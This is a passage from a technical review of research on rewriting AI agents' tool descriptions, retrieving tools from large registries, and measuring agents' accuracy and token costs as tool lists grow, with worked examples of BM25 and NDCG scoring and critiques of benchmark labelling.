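Better results also required a larger search. On one set of StableToolBench requests, Llama-3.3-70B scored 64.3% without the method, 65.2% with a search over 3 candidates, 68.9% with 45 and 70.7% with 135. The whole study used about a million language-model calls.

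Some tools are also hard to explore by trial and error. A model is unlikely to guess a long booking number or a login token that only another tool can supply. Experimenting with the travel company's `transfer_money` tool could send real money, so the company would need a test account that behaves like the real one.

### Editing from logged mistakes

Verification-guided context optimisation (VGCO), published in December 2025, starts from requests whose correct calls are already known. It divides each tool's record into a summary for searching the registry, a description and a parameter schema. An agent attempts the requests, and an editor model revises the summaries using the cases in which the search missed the right tool. The system keeps the changes only if the score rises. It then repeats the same process for descriptions, using cases in which the agent chose the wrong tool, and for schemas,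 using cases in which it supplied wrong arguments.

Some useful edits are small. One description had a tool retrieving information "for a specific product ID". The editor changed this to "a single product ID per call", so that a model asked about two products would make two calls.

Li and colleagues tested VGCO on the 100 most common tools in xLAM, a large set of synthetic requests. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent and tried three different editors.

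| Percentage correct | Original | Llama-3.3-70B edits | Claude Sonnet 4 edits | Claude Sonnet 4.5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools found by the search | 79.0 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| Tools selected | 71.5 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Arguments | 57.5 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| All three multiplied | 32.5 | 48.7 | 50.7 | 61.0 |

The last row is the paper's "final accuracy", which would equal the share of requests that succeed only if errors at the three stages were independent, so the separate rates are more reliable. Much of the gain is not specific to VGCO. DRAFT, an earlier system that rewrites documentation by trial and error, reached 56.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as editor.

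Li and colleagues split the data so that the test requests were new to the editor, but every combination of tools in the test set also appeared in the training set. The results therefore show that the edits work for new requests to familiar tools, but not how well they work for new combinations of tools.

When Claude Sonnet 4 edited the tool definitions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correct tool selection on BFCL rose from 69.1% to 96.9% and correct arguments from 55.8% to 94.7%. The starting scores are surprisingly low, given that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had scored 91.5% on the original single-turn BFCL requests that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor used.

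Missing information may explain part of the difference. Several of Li and colleagues' example "raw" definitions have empty parameter lists. One tool, `is_power_of_two`, had no input for the number to check until the editor added one. A model can't reliably guess the name of an unlisted parameter, so this edit is a basic repair. For another tool, which locates internet addresses, the editor read users' requests and then added the optional inputs `batch_mode` and `include_zip_code`. The evaluation compared the structure of calls without running the tools, so it could not show whether the real tool would accept these inputs.

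The editor also depended heavily on its instructions, which included examples of good and bad edits. Without them, tool selection on BFCL reached only 74.9%, not much better than with the raw definitions.

### Training a model to rewrite

All three of these systems have to do new work for every tool, and two of them need trial calls or logs. Guo and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to improve a description using only the existing definition. They call the method Trace-Free+, because it doesn't need traces (records of an agent's calls and their results) once it is in use. They built it in February 2026 in four steps:

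1. They collected 991 working tools and had a model write 2,189 requests, most of which needed several calls in sequence.
2. A model rewrote each description according to general guidelines, which drew on Anthropic's published advice.
3. An agent attempted the requests. The researchers turned its failures into rules, such as which formats a parameter accepts, and used them to refine the descriptions.
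4. Qwen3-4B learned to produce the refined descriptions from the originals. Early in training, only 10% of its examples came without a summary of the traces. Later, 90% did.

The tests used RestBench and 4,585 StableToolBench tools that were not in the training data, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The table gives the percentage of requests in which every step succeeded.

| Descriptions | StableToolBench, several steps | StableToolBench, one step | Film database | Spotify |
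|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5 | 59.2 | 49.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten from guidelines | 41.5 | 61.6 | 58.0 | 45.7 |
| Rewriter trained without traces | 44.1 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 44.7 |
| Trace-Free+ | 44.6 | 60.7 | 74.9 | 49.3 |

Since every row used the corrected schemas, repairs to missing parameters or wrong types can't explain these differences. The descriptions themselves must have helped.

General guidelines account for much of the improvement. On StableToolBench requests with several steps, they produced 8.0 of the 11.1 points that Trace-Free+ gained, and they did slightly better than Trace-Free+ on single steps. Developers' guides offer similar advice without measurements, so these results are evidence that the advice works.

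Training with traces helps less consistently. It added only 0.5 points on the multi-step StableToolBench requests, but 17.2 points on the film database. The film test has just 100 requests, so other services may not show such a large benefit.

These scores also come from a somewhat artificial test. After each step, the evaluator ran the correct tool even if the agent had chosen another, so that one mistake would not affect the next step. GPT-4.1 both acted as the agent and labeled the correct tools. Of 100 labels checked manually, 96 were correct.

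### What each method needs and where it works

| Method | Needed for a new tool | Evidence across models | Largest test of tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyTool | Existing documentation and a capable model | Large gains in its own tests, mixed results later | 50 candidates |
| PLAY2PROMPT | Safe trial calls | Six models gained, each after a search based on its own errors | About 5 functions per request |
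| VGCO | Requests with known right calls, and the agent's mistakes on them | Three models gained, each from edits based on its own errors | 100 tools, 10 shown at a time |
| Trace-Free+ | The existing definition | The same rewriter helped four models | More than 150 candidates |

Trace-Free+ has the best evidence that its gains carry over. Without retraining, it produced descriptions that raised scores on BFCL's second version for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The gains were only 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, but BFCL's tools are simple and each request comes with only a few.

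Gains from better descriptions can also carry over further than gains from training the agent. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, new descriptions raised the RestBench score from 54.1% to 62.1%, while fine-tuning the model on StableToolBench tools raised it only to 55.0%. Doing both raised it to 62.9%.

To test larger collections, Guo and colleagues added up to 150 irrelevant or related tools to each StableToolBench request and did not correct the agent's choices. Trace-Free+ raised the share of requests completed by an average of 60.89% relative to the original descriptions. With an improvement of that size, an agent that completed 20% of requests would complete about 32%. But 90% of the added tools were chosen at random from other categories, so a registry with hundreds of similar email tools would probably be a harder test.

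The methods suit different situations. A company with a new tool has no logs of mistakes, so it could start with written guidelines and then make trial calls if they are safe. An established payment tool may have many logged errors and be too risky to experiment on, so editing from logs suits it better.

### False constraints and outdated definitions

A rewriter that never calls the tool can invent rules. The original definition of a tool for looking up players' trophies in a video game gave a default limit of 50 results. Trace-Free+ added that the limit must be between 1 and 100 and that the server rejects anything higher, neither of which was in the original. For a tool that scores how walkable an address is, the original definition required a URL-encoded address, and the rewrite prohibited URL encoding. Guo and colleagues present both rewrites as successes, but acknowledge that the model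 may invent constraints and that they have not measured how often. A false limit could stop an agent from making a valid call. A single trial call with a limit of 101 would test whether the trophy tool's limit is real.

Rewriting can also target the wrong problem, since an agent may fail because of its general instructions or a broken server. To address this, *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) has a model diagnose each failure before planning any edits, while *JTPRO* (2026) revises the agent's general instructions and the tool definitions together. *DOCSCHISEL* also bases every new version on the original documentation, because repeated rewriting can gradually change the meaning.

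An accurate rewrite can become outdated. Fang and colleagues found a finance tool whose definition required `start_date` and `end_date`, although the server called these parameters `from` and `to` and made both optional. PLAY2PROMPT eventually found the right names, but it would have to repeat the search after another change.

A tool's definition can also need revision when the tool itself hasn't changed. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on MCP servers that change, simulates the addition of a new tool and updates the descriptions of related tools to make the differences clear. For instance, if the travel company added a forecasting tool, the converter's warning not to use it for forecasts should also name the new tool. Developers could catch many of these problems by rerunning a saved set of requests whenever a tool or model changes, as long as they also update the expected calls.

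## Tests of retrieval over large registries

An agent with a few dozen tools can read every definition, but one connected to thousands usually can't, because the definitions wouldn't all fit in its context. In tool retrieval, software searches the registry first and shows the model only the most relevant definitions, often five or ten.

In the largest tests, general-purpose search methods usually failed to find every tool a request needed. Training them on tool data helped considerably, but expanding thin documentation helped most of them only slightly. The scores are hard to interpret because benchmarks count many usable tools as wrong, which understates performance. The benchmarks also use requests and search instructions that models wrote while they could see the right tools, which probably inflates the scores.

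### Keyword search, embeddings and reranking

BM25, a standard method of keyword search, scores a definition *d* for a request *q* by the words they share:

score(*q*, *d*) = Σ ln(*N*/*n*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b*ℓ/*L*))

The sum runs over the words in the request. *N* is the number of definitions in the registry, *n* is the number that contain the word, and *f* is how often the word occurs in this definition. ℓ is the definition's length, *L* is the average length, and *k* and *b* are constants. (Versions differ slightly in the logarithm.)

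The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a registry of 43,000 tools, a word found in 43 definitions has a weight of about 6.9, and a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. The rest of the formula makes each additional repetition of a word count for less and reduces the scores of long definitions.

BM25 doesn't match synonyms. Suppose a customer asks what 80 dollars are worth in euros. The definition of `convert_currency` contains the word "worth", but it has "USD" and "EUR" instead of "dollars" and "euros", so BM25 matches only "worth".

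Embedding search is meant to match meanings instead. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. *ToolLibGen* (2025) describes a system that joins each tool's name and description and stores the vector for the combined text. When the agent needs a tool, it writes a description of what the tool should do. The system turns this description into a vector and returns the tools with the nearest vectors. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, **q**·**d** / (|**q**||**d**|), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. This system doesn't search the parameter schema, so clearer parameter explanations there would not make a tool easier to find.

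Both methods are fast because they can process the definitions in advance. A reranker reads the request together with each definition, so it might detect that a tool forecasts exchange rates when the customer wants today's, but it is slower. Developers therefore use rerankers only to reorder the first results, perhaps the top 100, and a reranker can't recover a tool that the first search missed.

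### Scoring one request

Suppose a customer asks the travel company's agent to convert a 900-dollar hotel bill into euros and pay it. The agent needs two tools, `convert_currency` and `transfer_money`. Researchers commonly score the first ten search results in three ways:

- Recall at 10 is the share of the needed tools that appear in the top ten.
- Completeness at 10 is 1 if all the needed tools appear there and 0 otherwise.
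- NDCG at 10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also rewards placing the needed tools near the top.

NDCG adds 1/log₂(rank + 1) for each needed tool in the top ten, then divides the sum by that of a perfect ranking. With two needed tools, the sum for a perfect ranking is 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 = 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. If the converter ranks first and the payment tool fourth, the sum is 1 + 1/log₂5 = 1.431, so the NDCG is 1.431/1.631 = 0.877.

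| Rank of `convert_currency` | Rank of `transfer_money` | Recall | Completeness | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.877 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.362 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.613 |

The last ranking has a higher NDCG than the one above it, but the agent can't pay the bill with the tools it includes. If the model will read all ten definitions, completeness is usually the better measure. Ranking still matters when several tools could do the job, because models tend to choose tools near the top of a list.

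Most papers emphasise NDCG and multiply it by 100, as the rest of this section does.

### General-purpose search on 43,000 tools

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, March 2025) introduced ToolRet, a benchmark that combines more than 30 existing datasets into 7,615 tasks and 43,215 tools. About 37,000 of the tools are web services, and the rest are code functions and applications described in ordinary prose.

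Each task pairs a request with the tools that its original dataset marked as correct. GPT-4o wrote an instruction for each task describing the kind of tool to look for. The table gives scores for searches with the request alone and with the instruction added.

| Search method | NDCG, request alone | Completeness, request alone | NDCG, with instruction | Completeness, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
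| BM25 | 22.3 | 22.2 | 36.5 | 39.0 |
| ColBERT | 19.5 | 18.7 | 23.8 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large | 23.0 | 22.9 | 38.5 | 39.7 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 33.8 | 32.1 | 42.7 | 43.4 |
| NV-Embed-v1, then the BGE-Gemma reranker | 35.5 | 34.1 | 47.5 | 48.9 |

Given only the request, NV-Embed-v1, the best of the 17 embedding models, found all the labelled tools for only about a third of the requests. BM25 beat 11 of the embedding models. Shi and colleagues also tried eight rerankers, including GPT-3.5, on NV-Embed-v1's results, and only one improved the average NDCG.

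Shi and colleagues give two explanations. Requests and tool documents share little wording. Their overlap score is 0.06, compared with 0.27 for MTEB, a standard collection of tests for embedding models. The models had also learned to find passages that answer questions, which is a different task from finding a tool. Sengupta, Zhou and colleagues also observe in *ToolDreamer* that users' requests often don't match the language of tool descriptions.

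Retrieval scores also depend on the size and mixture of the collection. When each search covered only the tools from the task's own dataset, NV-Embed-v1's NDCG rose from 33.8 to 59.7. These searches were much easier because many of the datasets have fewer than 200 tools. They also excluded tools from other datasets that could do the same job but would have counted as wrong.

Shi and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that similar tools often differ in useful ways, and that a retriever should find the most suitable one. For example, a search tool with a language setting is the best choice for a request for news in Chinese. This argument is reasonable when the label identifies the best tool, but each label came from a dataset whose creators were not comparing its tools with those in the other datasets.

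### Training on tool data and its effect on agents

Shi and colleagues also assembled 205,826 training examples from ToolBench, ToolACE and APIGen. Each example had a request, an instruction, the correct tools and several wrong tools that NV-Embed-v1 had retrieved. Training moved a request's vector closer to the vectors of the correct tools than to those of the wrong ones.

Training raised NDCG by 7 to 10 points for all four retrieval models. BGE-large, for example, rose from 23.0 to 33.0, nearly matching the much larger NV-Embed-v1. But about two-fifths of the test tasks come from the same three sources as the training data, so the gain might be smaller on an unfamiliar registry.

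Shi and colleagues tested whether better retrieval helps agents by running GPT-3.5 and ToolLlama, an open model trained to use tools, on ToolBench tasks. They replaced the tools the benchmark normally supplies with retrieved ones. The table gives results for GPT-3.5 with BGE-large on the benchmark's three groups of tasks. The pass rate is the percentage of tasks completed.

| Tools given to GPT-3.5 | G1: NDCG | G1: pass rate | G2: NDCG | G2: pass rate | G3: NDCG | G3: pass rate |
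|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved before training | 34.3 | 50.6 | 9.5 | 49.0 | 29.7 | 56.9 |
| Retrieved after training | 71.1 | 59.5 | 18.1 | 58.4 | 67.9 | 59.2 |
| Supplied by ToolBench | – | 62.0 | – | 57.2 | – | 67.4 |

Pass rates rose by 2.3 to 9.6 points in all 24 comparisons (four retrievers, two agents and three groups). Better retrieval therefore helps, but the change in NDCG poorly predicts how much. In G3, BGE-large's NDCG more than doubled, but the pass rate rose only 2.3 points. In G2, NDCG reached only 18.1, yet the pass rate rose 9.4 points and slightly exceeded the rate achieved with the tools that ToolBench supplies.

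The other three trained retrievers also beat ToolBench's own selection in G2 when GPT-3.5 was the agent, so many of the unlabelled tools could probably do the job. A lenient pass rate might also explain part of the result.

### Adding to thin documentation

Besides training the retriever, developers can improve the text it searches. In *Tools are under-documented*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to examine 300 of ToolRet's tool documents. The model classified 41.6% of them as lacking either a clear statement of what the tool does or guidance on when to use it.

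They then built Tool-DE, a version of ToolRet with fuller documents. (The 2026 conference version, *Tools Are Under-Documented*, calls it Tool-REX.) The procedure had four steps:

1. Qwen3-32B read each document and wrote a short profile of the tool. The profile always stated the tool's function and listed some search tags. If the document supported them, it could also include when to use the tool, its limitations and example uses.
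2. Llama-3.1-70B checked the profile against the original document.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the roughly 600 profiles that failed, about 1.5% of the total.
4. Human annotators checked 100 of the rewritten profiles and approved them all.

The published human check therefore didn't cover the 98.5% of profiles that the first two models had produced and approved.

One tool finds forthcoming films in China. Its original description refers to "coming films", while a user asked for "upcoming movies". With the new profile, which included the tags "upcoming" and "movie details", the tool rose from outside the top ten to fourth place.

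Lu and colleagues tested each field by adding it alone to the original documents, then by removing it from the full profiles, using BM25 and GritLM, an embedding model. The statement of function was the most consistently useful field. Example uses helped least and often lowered scores, so the final version omits them. Lu and colleagues are less clear about which other fields helped, crediting the tags in the main text but the guidance on when to use a tool in a figure caption.

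Example uses may have added little because the model wrote them from documentation that was already in the index. The result concerns only finding a tool, so it doesn't conflict with the EasyTool experiments, in which examples helped models fill in arguments after they had the definition.

The final profiles lengthened the average document from 132 to 178 tokens. The benefit was usually small for retrievers with no extra training, with an average NDCG gain of 0.7 points across eight retrievers. NDCG rose from 36.4 to 39.4 for BM25 and from 41.1 to 43.5 for GritLM, but stayed at 46.2 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and fell from 40.0 to 38.9 for E5-Mistral. Completeness fell slightly for the two largest Qwen3 models.

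Fuller documents helped more when the retriever was also trained on them. Training Qwen3-Embedding-4B with the original documents raised its NDCG from 45.5 to 49.2. Using the fuller documents for both training and testing raised it to 52.2. A reranker trained on the fuller documents brought NDCG to 56.4 and completeness to 56.6%, so the system still missed at least one labelled tool for 43% of requests.

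A profile can also improve a tool's ranking while misdescribing the tool. In the original document for a payment tool, the amount is one "to send or request", but the generated profile describes the tool as supporting only sending money. With that profile, the tool rose from outside the top ten to second place for a query about sending someone $93. An agent that read the profile might reject the tool when a user wanted to request a payment. A registry could reduce this risk by using generated text only for searching and showing the agent the original definition.

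### Equivalent tools that counted as wrong

Tool-DE kept ToolRet's labels, so it could still penalise a retriever for finding a usable tool that the labels omit. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (September 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. One request is for historical events on a particular date. Tool-DE accepts only `QueryHistoryToday`, although Zhu and colleagues found four other tools that do the same job.

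They expanded the accepted answers for 7,360 requests in three stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3.2 divided each request into parts, one for each labelled tool.
2. Qwen3-Embedding-4B retrieved 20 candidate tools for each part. GPT-4o mini compared them with the labelled tool and accepted those that could replace it.
3. Software assembled the accepted tools into combinations, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked whether each combination could fulfil the whole request.

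If the hotel request had three suitable converters and two suitable payment tools, for example, there would be six combinations to check.

The resulting benchmark, ToolEq, has an average of 5.3 accepted combinations per request instead of one. Of the 13,506 parts, 67.9% had at least one equivalent tool that the earlier scoring would have marked wrong.

ToolEq scores a retriever's list *L* against every accepted combination *C* and keeps the best result:

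ToolEq score = max over *C* of NDCG(*L*, *C*)

In the last row of the hotel example, `transfer_money` ranked 14th. If an equivalent payment tool ranked fourth, counting it as correct would raise NDCG from 0.613 to 0.877 and completeness from 0 to 1.

The next table shows average NDCG across ToolEq's three tool categories, calculated from the published results. Lu and colleagues trained the Tool-Embed retriever, starting from the Qwen3 model of the same size.

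| Retriever | Original labels | Equivalents accepted | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 39.4 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 40.3 | 44.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 42.7 | 50.2 | 7.5 |
| Tool-Embed-0.6B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 44.9 | 53.3 | 8.5 |
| Tool-Embed-4B | 52.0 | 57.1 | 5.1 |

With the original labels, training appeared to raise the smaller model's score by 6.4 points and the larger model's by 7.2. When equivalents were also accepted, the gains were 4.5 and 3.8 points, which is 30% and 47% less. On code functions, accepting equivalents moved the larger trained model from 2.1 points ahead of its untrained counterpart to 0.3 behind.

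### Testing the ToolEq result

The rise in scores is weak evidence by itself. Each original answer is still accepted, so taking the best match can never lower a score, and even mistaken extra labels could raise it. The smaller gap between trained and untrained retrievers is stronger evidence, because both had the same extra chances to match. Zhu and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent gain from training came from learning to prefer whichever tool the dataset had labelled.

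But the new labels may favour retrievers that rank tools similarly to Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which chose all the candidates and was also one of the retrievers in the comparison. If it ranked an equivalent tool below 20th place for the relevant part of a request, no retriever could get credit for finding that tool.

The results give some reason for concern. The three untrained Qwen3 models gained 7.5 to 8.5 points from the new labels, while the other five untrained retrievers gained 4.6 to 6.3, or 5.5 on average. If the Qwen3 models had also gained 5.5 points, training would still appear to add about 6.5 points for the smaller model and 6.8 for the larger one, and nearly all of the reported reduction in training's benefit would disappear.

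Qwen3 models may be better at finding equivalents, so this calculation doesn't show that the labels are biased. Zhu and colleagues also used the same method on a collection of 17,810 skills, documents that teach an agent how to do particular tasks. There, the untrained Qwen3 models gained about as much as the others, which counts against a general bias towards them. Most of the advantage from training also remained. An 8-billion-parameter retriever trained on skills led the untrained Qwen3 model by 24.4 points with the original labels and 21.0 with equivalents accepted.

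The figure of 30% to 47% is therefore provisional. Collecting candidates from all ten retrievers instead of one would be a simple way to check it.

Differences in how researchers run a retriever can also change its score by more than the effects being studied. GritLM averaged 31.8 on Tool-DE in this study but 43.5 when Lu and colleagues tested it. But the two studies' scores for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Tool-Embed models agree to within about a point.

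The labels could also include tools that aren't equivalent. Models supplied the labels without running the tools, and Zhu and colleagues describe only partial human spot checks and give no error rate. They say that Claude rejected combinations in which one service would need a login token from another, but in the published prompt they told Claude to assume that tokens and similar values could pass between tools. Claude might therefore have accepted a combination that logs in to one hotel site and books through another.

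A test with agents gives better evidence that many of the labels are right. Zhu and colleagues gave an agent 568 ToolBench tasks and replaced the supplied tools with equivalents. Pass rates were 3.5 to 6.5 points higher than with the original tools in all six groups of tasks, and 1.0 to 6.9 points higher than with tools found by ToolBench's own retriever.

If most of the supposed equivalents had been unsuitable, the agent should have done worse. It did better, perhaps because some of the original tools worked badly or the replacements had clearer definitions. Zhu and colleagues take the result only as evidence that many of the equivalents are usable. The result doesn't show whether the list is complete or favours Qwen3 models, and the estimate of the training gain depends on both.

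### Requests written from the answer

Missing labels make retrieval look worse than it is, but the way benchmarks generate their requests can make it look better. Zhu and colleagues describe the standard procedure as choosing some tools and asking a language model to write requests that those tools could fulfil. Because the model sees the tools' documentation, it can easily reuse the same terms, mention each tool's function and supply all the necessary inputs.

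For the currency converter, a model might write "Convert 80 USD to EUR at the daily reference rate," while a traveller might ask "Is 80 bucks a lot over there?" Even a keyword search could easily match the first request to the tool's definition, but the second doesn't mention currency or conversion. Requests written for a particular tool also always have a suitable match in the registry, so they can't test whether a search system can detect that no tool is suitable.

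The low word overlap in ToolRet suggests that its requests rarely copy long passages of documentation. But word overlap would not detect paraphrases, which embedding models are designed to match.

ToolRet's instructions are a clearer example of the problem. GPT-4o saw the correct tools while writing each instruction and was prompted to include their functional characteristics. Adding the instructions improved retrieval, which Shi and colleagues attribute in part to models' ability to follow instructions. BM25 has no such ability, yet its NDCG rose from 22.3 to 36.5 overall and from 21.2 to 41.9 on code functions, so the extra words must have matched the tools' documents.

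One request, for example, is for the number of commutes in a survey that took exactly 43 minutes. The correct tool is called `count_instances_with_specific_value_in_stem_leaf`, and the instruction is to find tools that "count instances equal to a specific value". Someone searching an unfamiliar registry wouldn't know to use those words.

The instructions also affect the later results. For several retrievers, the ToolRet scores in Lu and colleagues' paper closely match the scores with instructions, and Zhu and colleagues started from the same benchmark. The scores for requests alone, which reached only 35.5 for the best system in 2025, probably better indicate how general-purpose retrievers of that period would handle a user's own words.

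ToolEq's divided requests give retrievers even more help, because DeepSeek was given the labelled tools' documentation and told to make each part of a request resemble it as closely as possible. Searching separately for each part raised Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's score by 12.6 points. Zhu and colleagues rightly treat this as an upper bound. Fang found that a planner can also improve retrieval by dividing requests without being given the correct tools.

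### Adding requests to the index

*Re-Invoke* (2024) uses a language model to generate likely requests from each tool's documentation, then adds them to the documentation before indexing so that searches can match them. If a similar model wrote the benchmark's test requests from the same documentation, the two sets of requests could resemble each other more than either resembles what people type. The benchmark would then overstate how well the method works in practice.

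*Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval of Unused Tools* (Chakraborty, October 2026) studied a related method in which agents share past requests and add them to the index. The main test used 3,180 tools from StableToolBench and withheld past requests for some of them to simulate new tools. The table gives the percentage of test requests for which a correct tool appeared in the top five.

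| Text in the index | Established tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Documentation and past requests | 80.1 | 40.0 |
| Documentation and other tools' past requests | 51.0 | 42.4 |
| Documentation and other tools' documentation | 65.3 | 64.0 |

Adding past requests to the index made established tools easier to find but pushed many new tools out of the top five results. For example, when a user wanted to retrieve the products in a Shopify store, a suitable new tool was in the top five until the index included requests for other tools.

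Attaching requests to the wrong tools harmed new tools almost as much as attaching them to the right ones, while attaching the wrong documentation did much less harm. This may be because requests resemble one another simply by being requests, but Chakraborty considers it equally plausible that the past and test requests share a writing style, since they came from the same sources. Established tools improved only when the attached requests were about the right tool, and the wrong requests lowered their score to 51.0. Even so, a shared style could have made the improvement larger than it would be with requests from new users.

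The harm to new tools is largely avoidable. Chakraborty's alternative scores documentation and past requests separately:

score = (1 − *w*)*z*(*a*) + *wz*(*u*)

Here *a* is the request's similarity to the tool's documentation, *u* is its similarity to the closest past request for that tool, and *w* is the weight given to past requests. The function *z* puts both similarities on a common scale. A tool with no past requests keeps its documentation score, *z*(*a*), so being new does not lower its score, but an established tool with a closely matching past request can still rank above it.

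On StableToolBench, this method found a correct tool for 78.5% of requests that needed new tools and about 80.6% of those that needed established ones. On a collection of 2,159 MCP tools, adding past requests directly to the index reduced the success rate for new tools from 48.6% to 20.3%, while separate scoring kept it at about 50%.

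## Measurements of whole agents with many tools

A long list of tools makes every request more expensive and can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool, especially when several tools overlap. Loading definitions on demand removes most of that expense. Its effect on accuracy ranges from a 25-point gain in one of Anthropic's own tests to an 18-point loss in an independent one, and depends largely on whether the search finds every tool the agent needs.

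### The cost in tokens

Anthropic's November 2025 post introducing on-demand search describes an agent connected to five MCP servers. The definitions of its 58 tools take up 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything, including about 26,000 for GitHub's 35 tools and 21,000 for Slack's 11. Anthropic had seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

The number of tools is a poor guide to the cost. Slack's definitions average about 1,900 tokens each, while the 315 tools in a benchmark by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, average about 95. (This is an Alibaba team, separate from the two other teams led by a Li.)

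The cost of reading the tool list also recurs at every step. An average ComplexMCP task takes 11 rounds of tool calls, so the model reads the 30,000-token list 12 times, or 360,000 tokens. Providers usually charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 12 readings cost as much as 63,000 new tokens. At the prices Li and colleagues give, reading the list still costs nearly 12 times as much as everything the model writes.

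### Accuracy as the list grows

Li and colleagues tested whether a longer tool list alone harms performance by giving four models the same tasks and adding irrelevant tools. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 still performed well with the full set, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 completed markedly fewer tasks once they had more than 300 tools.

Larger registries can still make it harder for agents to choose the right tool. In tests for *JTPRO* that used the original tool definitions, GPT-5 chose the right tool 73.0% of the time with 500 tools and 67.7% with 1,000. But the share of fully correct calls barely changed, from 62.7% to 62.4%.

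Anthropic's current developer guide, *Tool search tool*, gives a much lower threshold. It warns that Claude gets worse at choosing tools once it has more than 30 to 50, but cites no test. There may be no single threshold, because 50 similar tools could easily be harder to choose between than 300 distinct ones.

Scores can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the tool list. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.2 in scenarios with one tool and 62.3 in those with seven. A model that copes with dozens of tool definitions is unlikely to struggle with seven, so the scenarios with more tools were probably harder. Scores fell further as the number of turns rose, from 82.3 for one turn to 51.2 for seven.

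*Δτ-Bench* (2026), from October, comes closest to separating irrelevant tools from competing ones. It simulates a collection of tools that changes over time, so that some tools become unavailable and better ones appear. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found 90% of the tools it needed, but about four-fifths of the tools it picked out were irrelevant. The benchmark then narrows the choice in stages:

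1. The agent can search the whole collection.
2. It gets only tools from the task's own subject area.
3. It gets only tools that the task uses in some version of the collection, including outdated and overlapping ones.
4. It gets only the right tools for the current version.

Performance improved at each stage, and markedly at the last. Removing irrelevant tools therefore helps, but an agent can still fail with a short list if it contains an outdated tool that looks as good as the current one. Also giving the agent the correct sequence of calls brought no further improvement.

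### Tools that interfere with one another

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that work well separately make an agent less effective when it has them all. Its main example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents share a task, including one that browses the web and one that uses the command line. If a developer adds another that uses GitHub's MCP server, the system has three ways to do any job involving GitHub, and they don't share their state. Switching to another branch of the code in the browser doesn't switch it on the command line, and permission to use the MCP server doesn't log the browser in. The agents may then spend extra steps resolving these mismatches, or fail.

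Microsoft presents this as an illustration and doesn't measure how often it happens. In 2025, it measured how common the conditions for interference are. Its researchers started servers from two registries, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub, and kept 1,470 that worked and weren't duplicates.

Most of the servers had four tools or fewer, so a long list of tools usually comes from connecting several servers. But the largest server had 256 tools, twice the maximum that OpenAI then allowed, and each of the next ten had more than 100.

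The survey also found name collisions among 775 tools. For example, 32 servers had a tool called `search`, and 11 had one called `get_user`. When an application connects to two servers whose tools share a name, the OpenAI Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, raises an error, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each name. The prefix makes the names unique, but the model still has to work out which search tool suits the request. Prefixes also don't help with the merely similar names the survey found, such as `web_search`, `search_web` and `google_search`.

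Long results can crowd out other information even when the tool definitions are short. Half of the 1,312 tools that the researchers called successfully returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one averaged 557,766, more than fits in GPT-5's context window. Searching for definitions doesn't shorten the results. To reduce what reaches the model, Anthropic lets it write a program that calls the tools and passes on only what the model needs to see. This reduced average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297.

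Servers also returned errors without flagging them. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of the 5,983 results with no error flag described errors. Ordinary users might see fewer errors, because many popular servers require a login that the researchers didn't have. But some of the messages were no use to anyone, such as an academic search tool's instruction to retry "with 0 or fewer IDs".

### How on-demand search works

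Suppose the travel company's agent has 300 tools and a customer asks what 250 dollars are worth in euros. With Anthropic's version of on-demand search, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The application sends all 300 definitions to Anthropic, with most of them marked as deferred.
2. Anthropic's software puts only the search tool and the non-deferred definitions in the model's context. The company recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools there.
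3. The model searches, either with a text pattern such as `.*currency.*` or with ordinary words, which the software matches using BM25.
4. The software compares the search with every tool's name, description, parameter names and parameter descriptions. It returns up to five matches unless the model asks for more.
5. The software adds the full definitions of those tools to the conversation.
6. The model calls `convert_currency` in the usual way, and it can use the tool again later without another search.

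A request can include up to 10,000 deferred tools. New definitions are added to the conversation rather than to the start of the prompt, so the provider can still reuse its earlier processing of the opening text.

The search depends on how tool definitions are worded. A search for `.*exchange.*` would miss the converter, whose definition never uses that word, and would return an empty list rather than an error message. The model might then proceed as if no such tool existed. Anthropic therefore suggests describing tools in the words users would use and listing the available kinds of tool in the system prompt.

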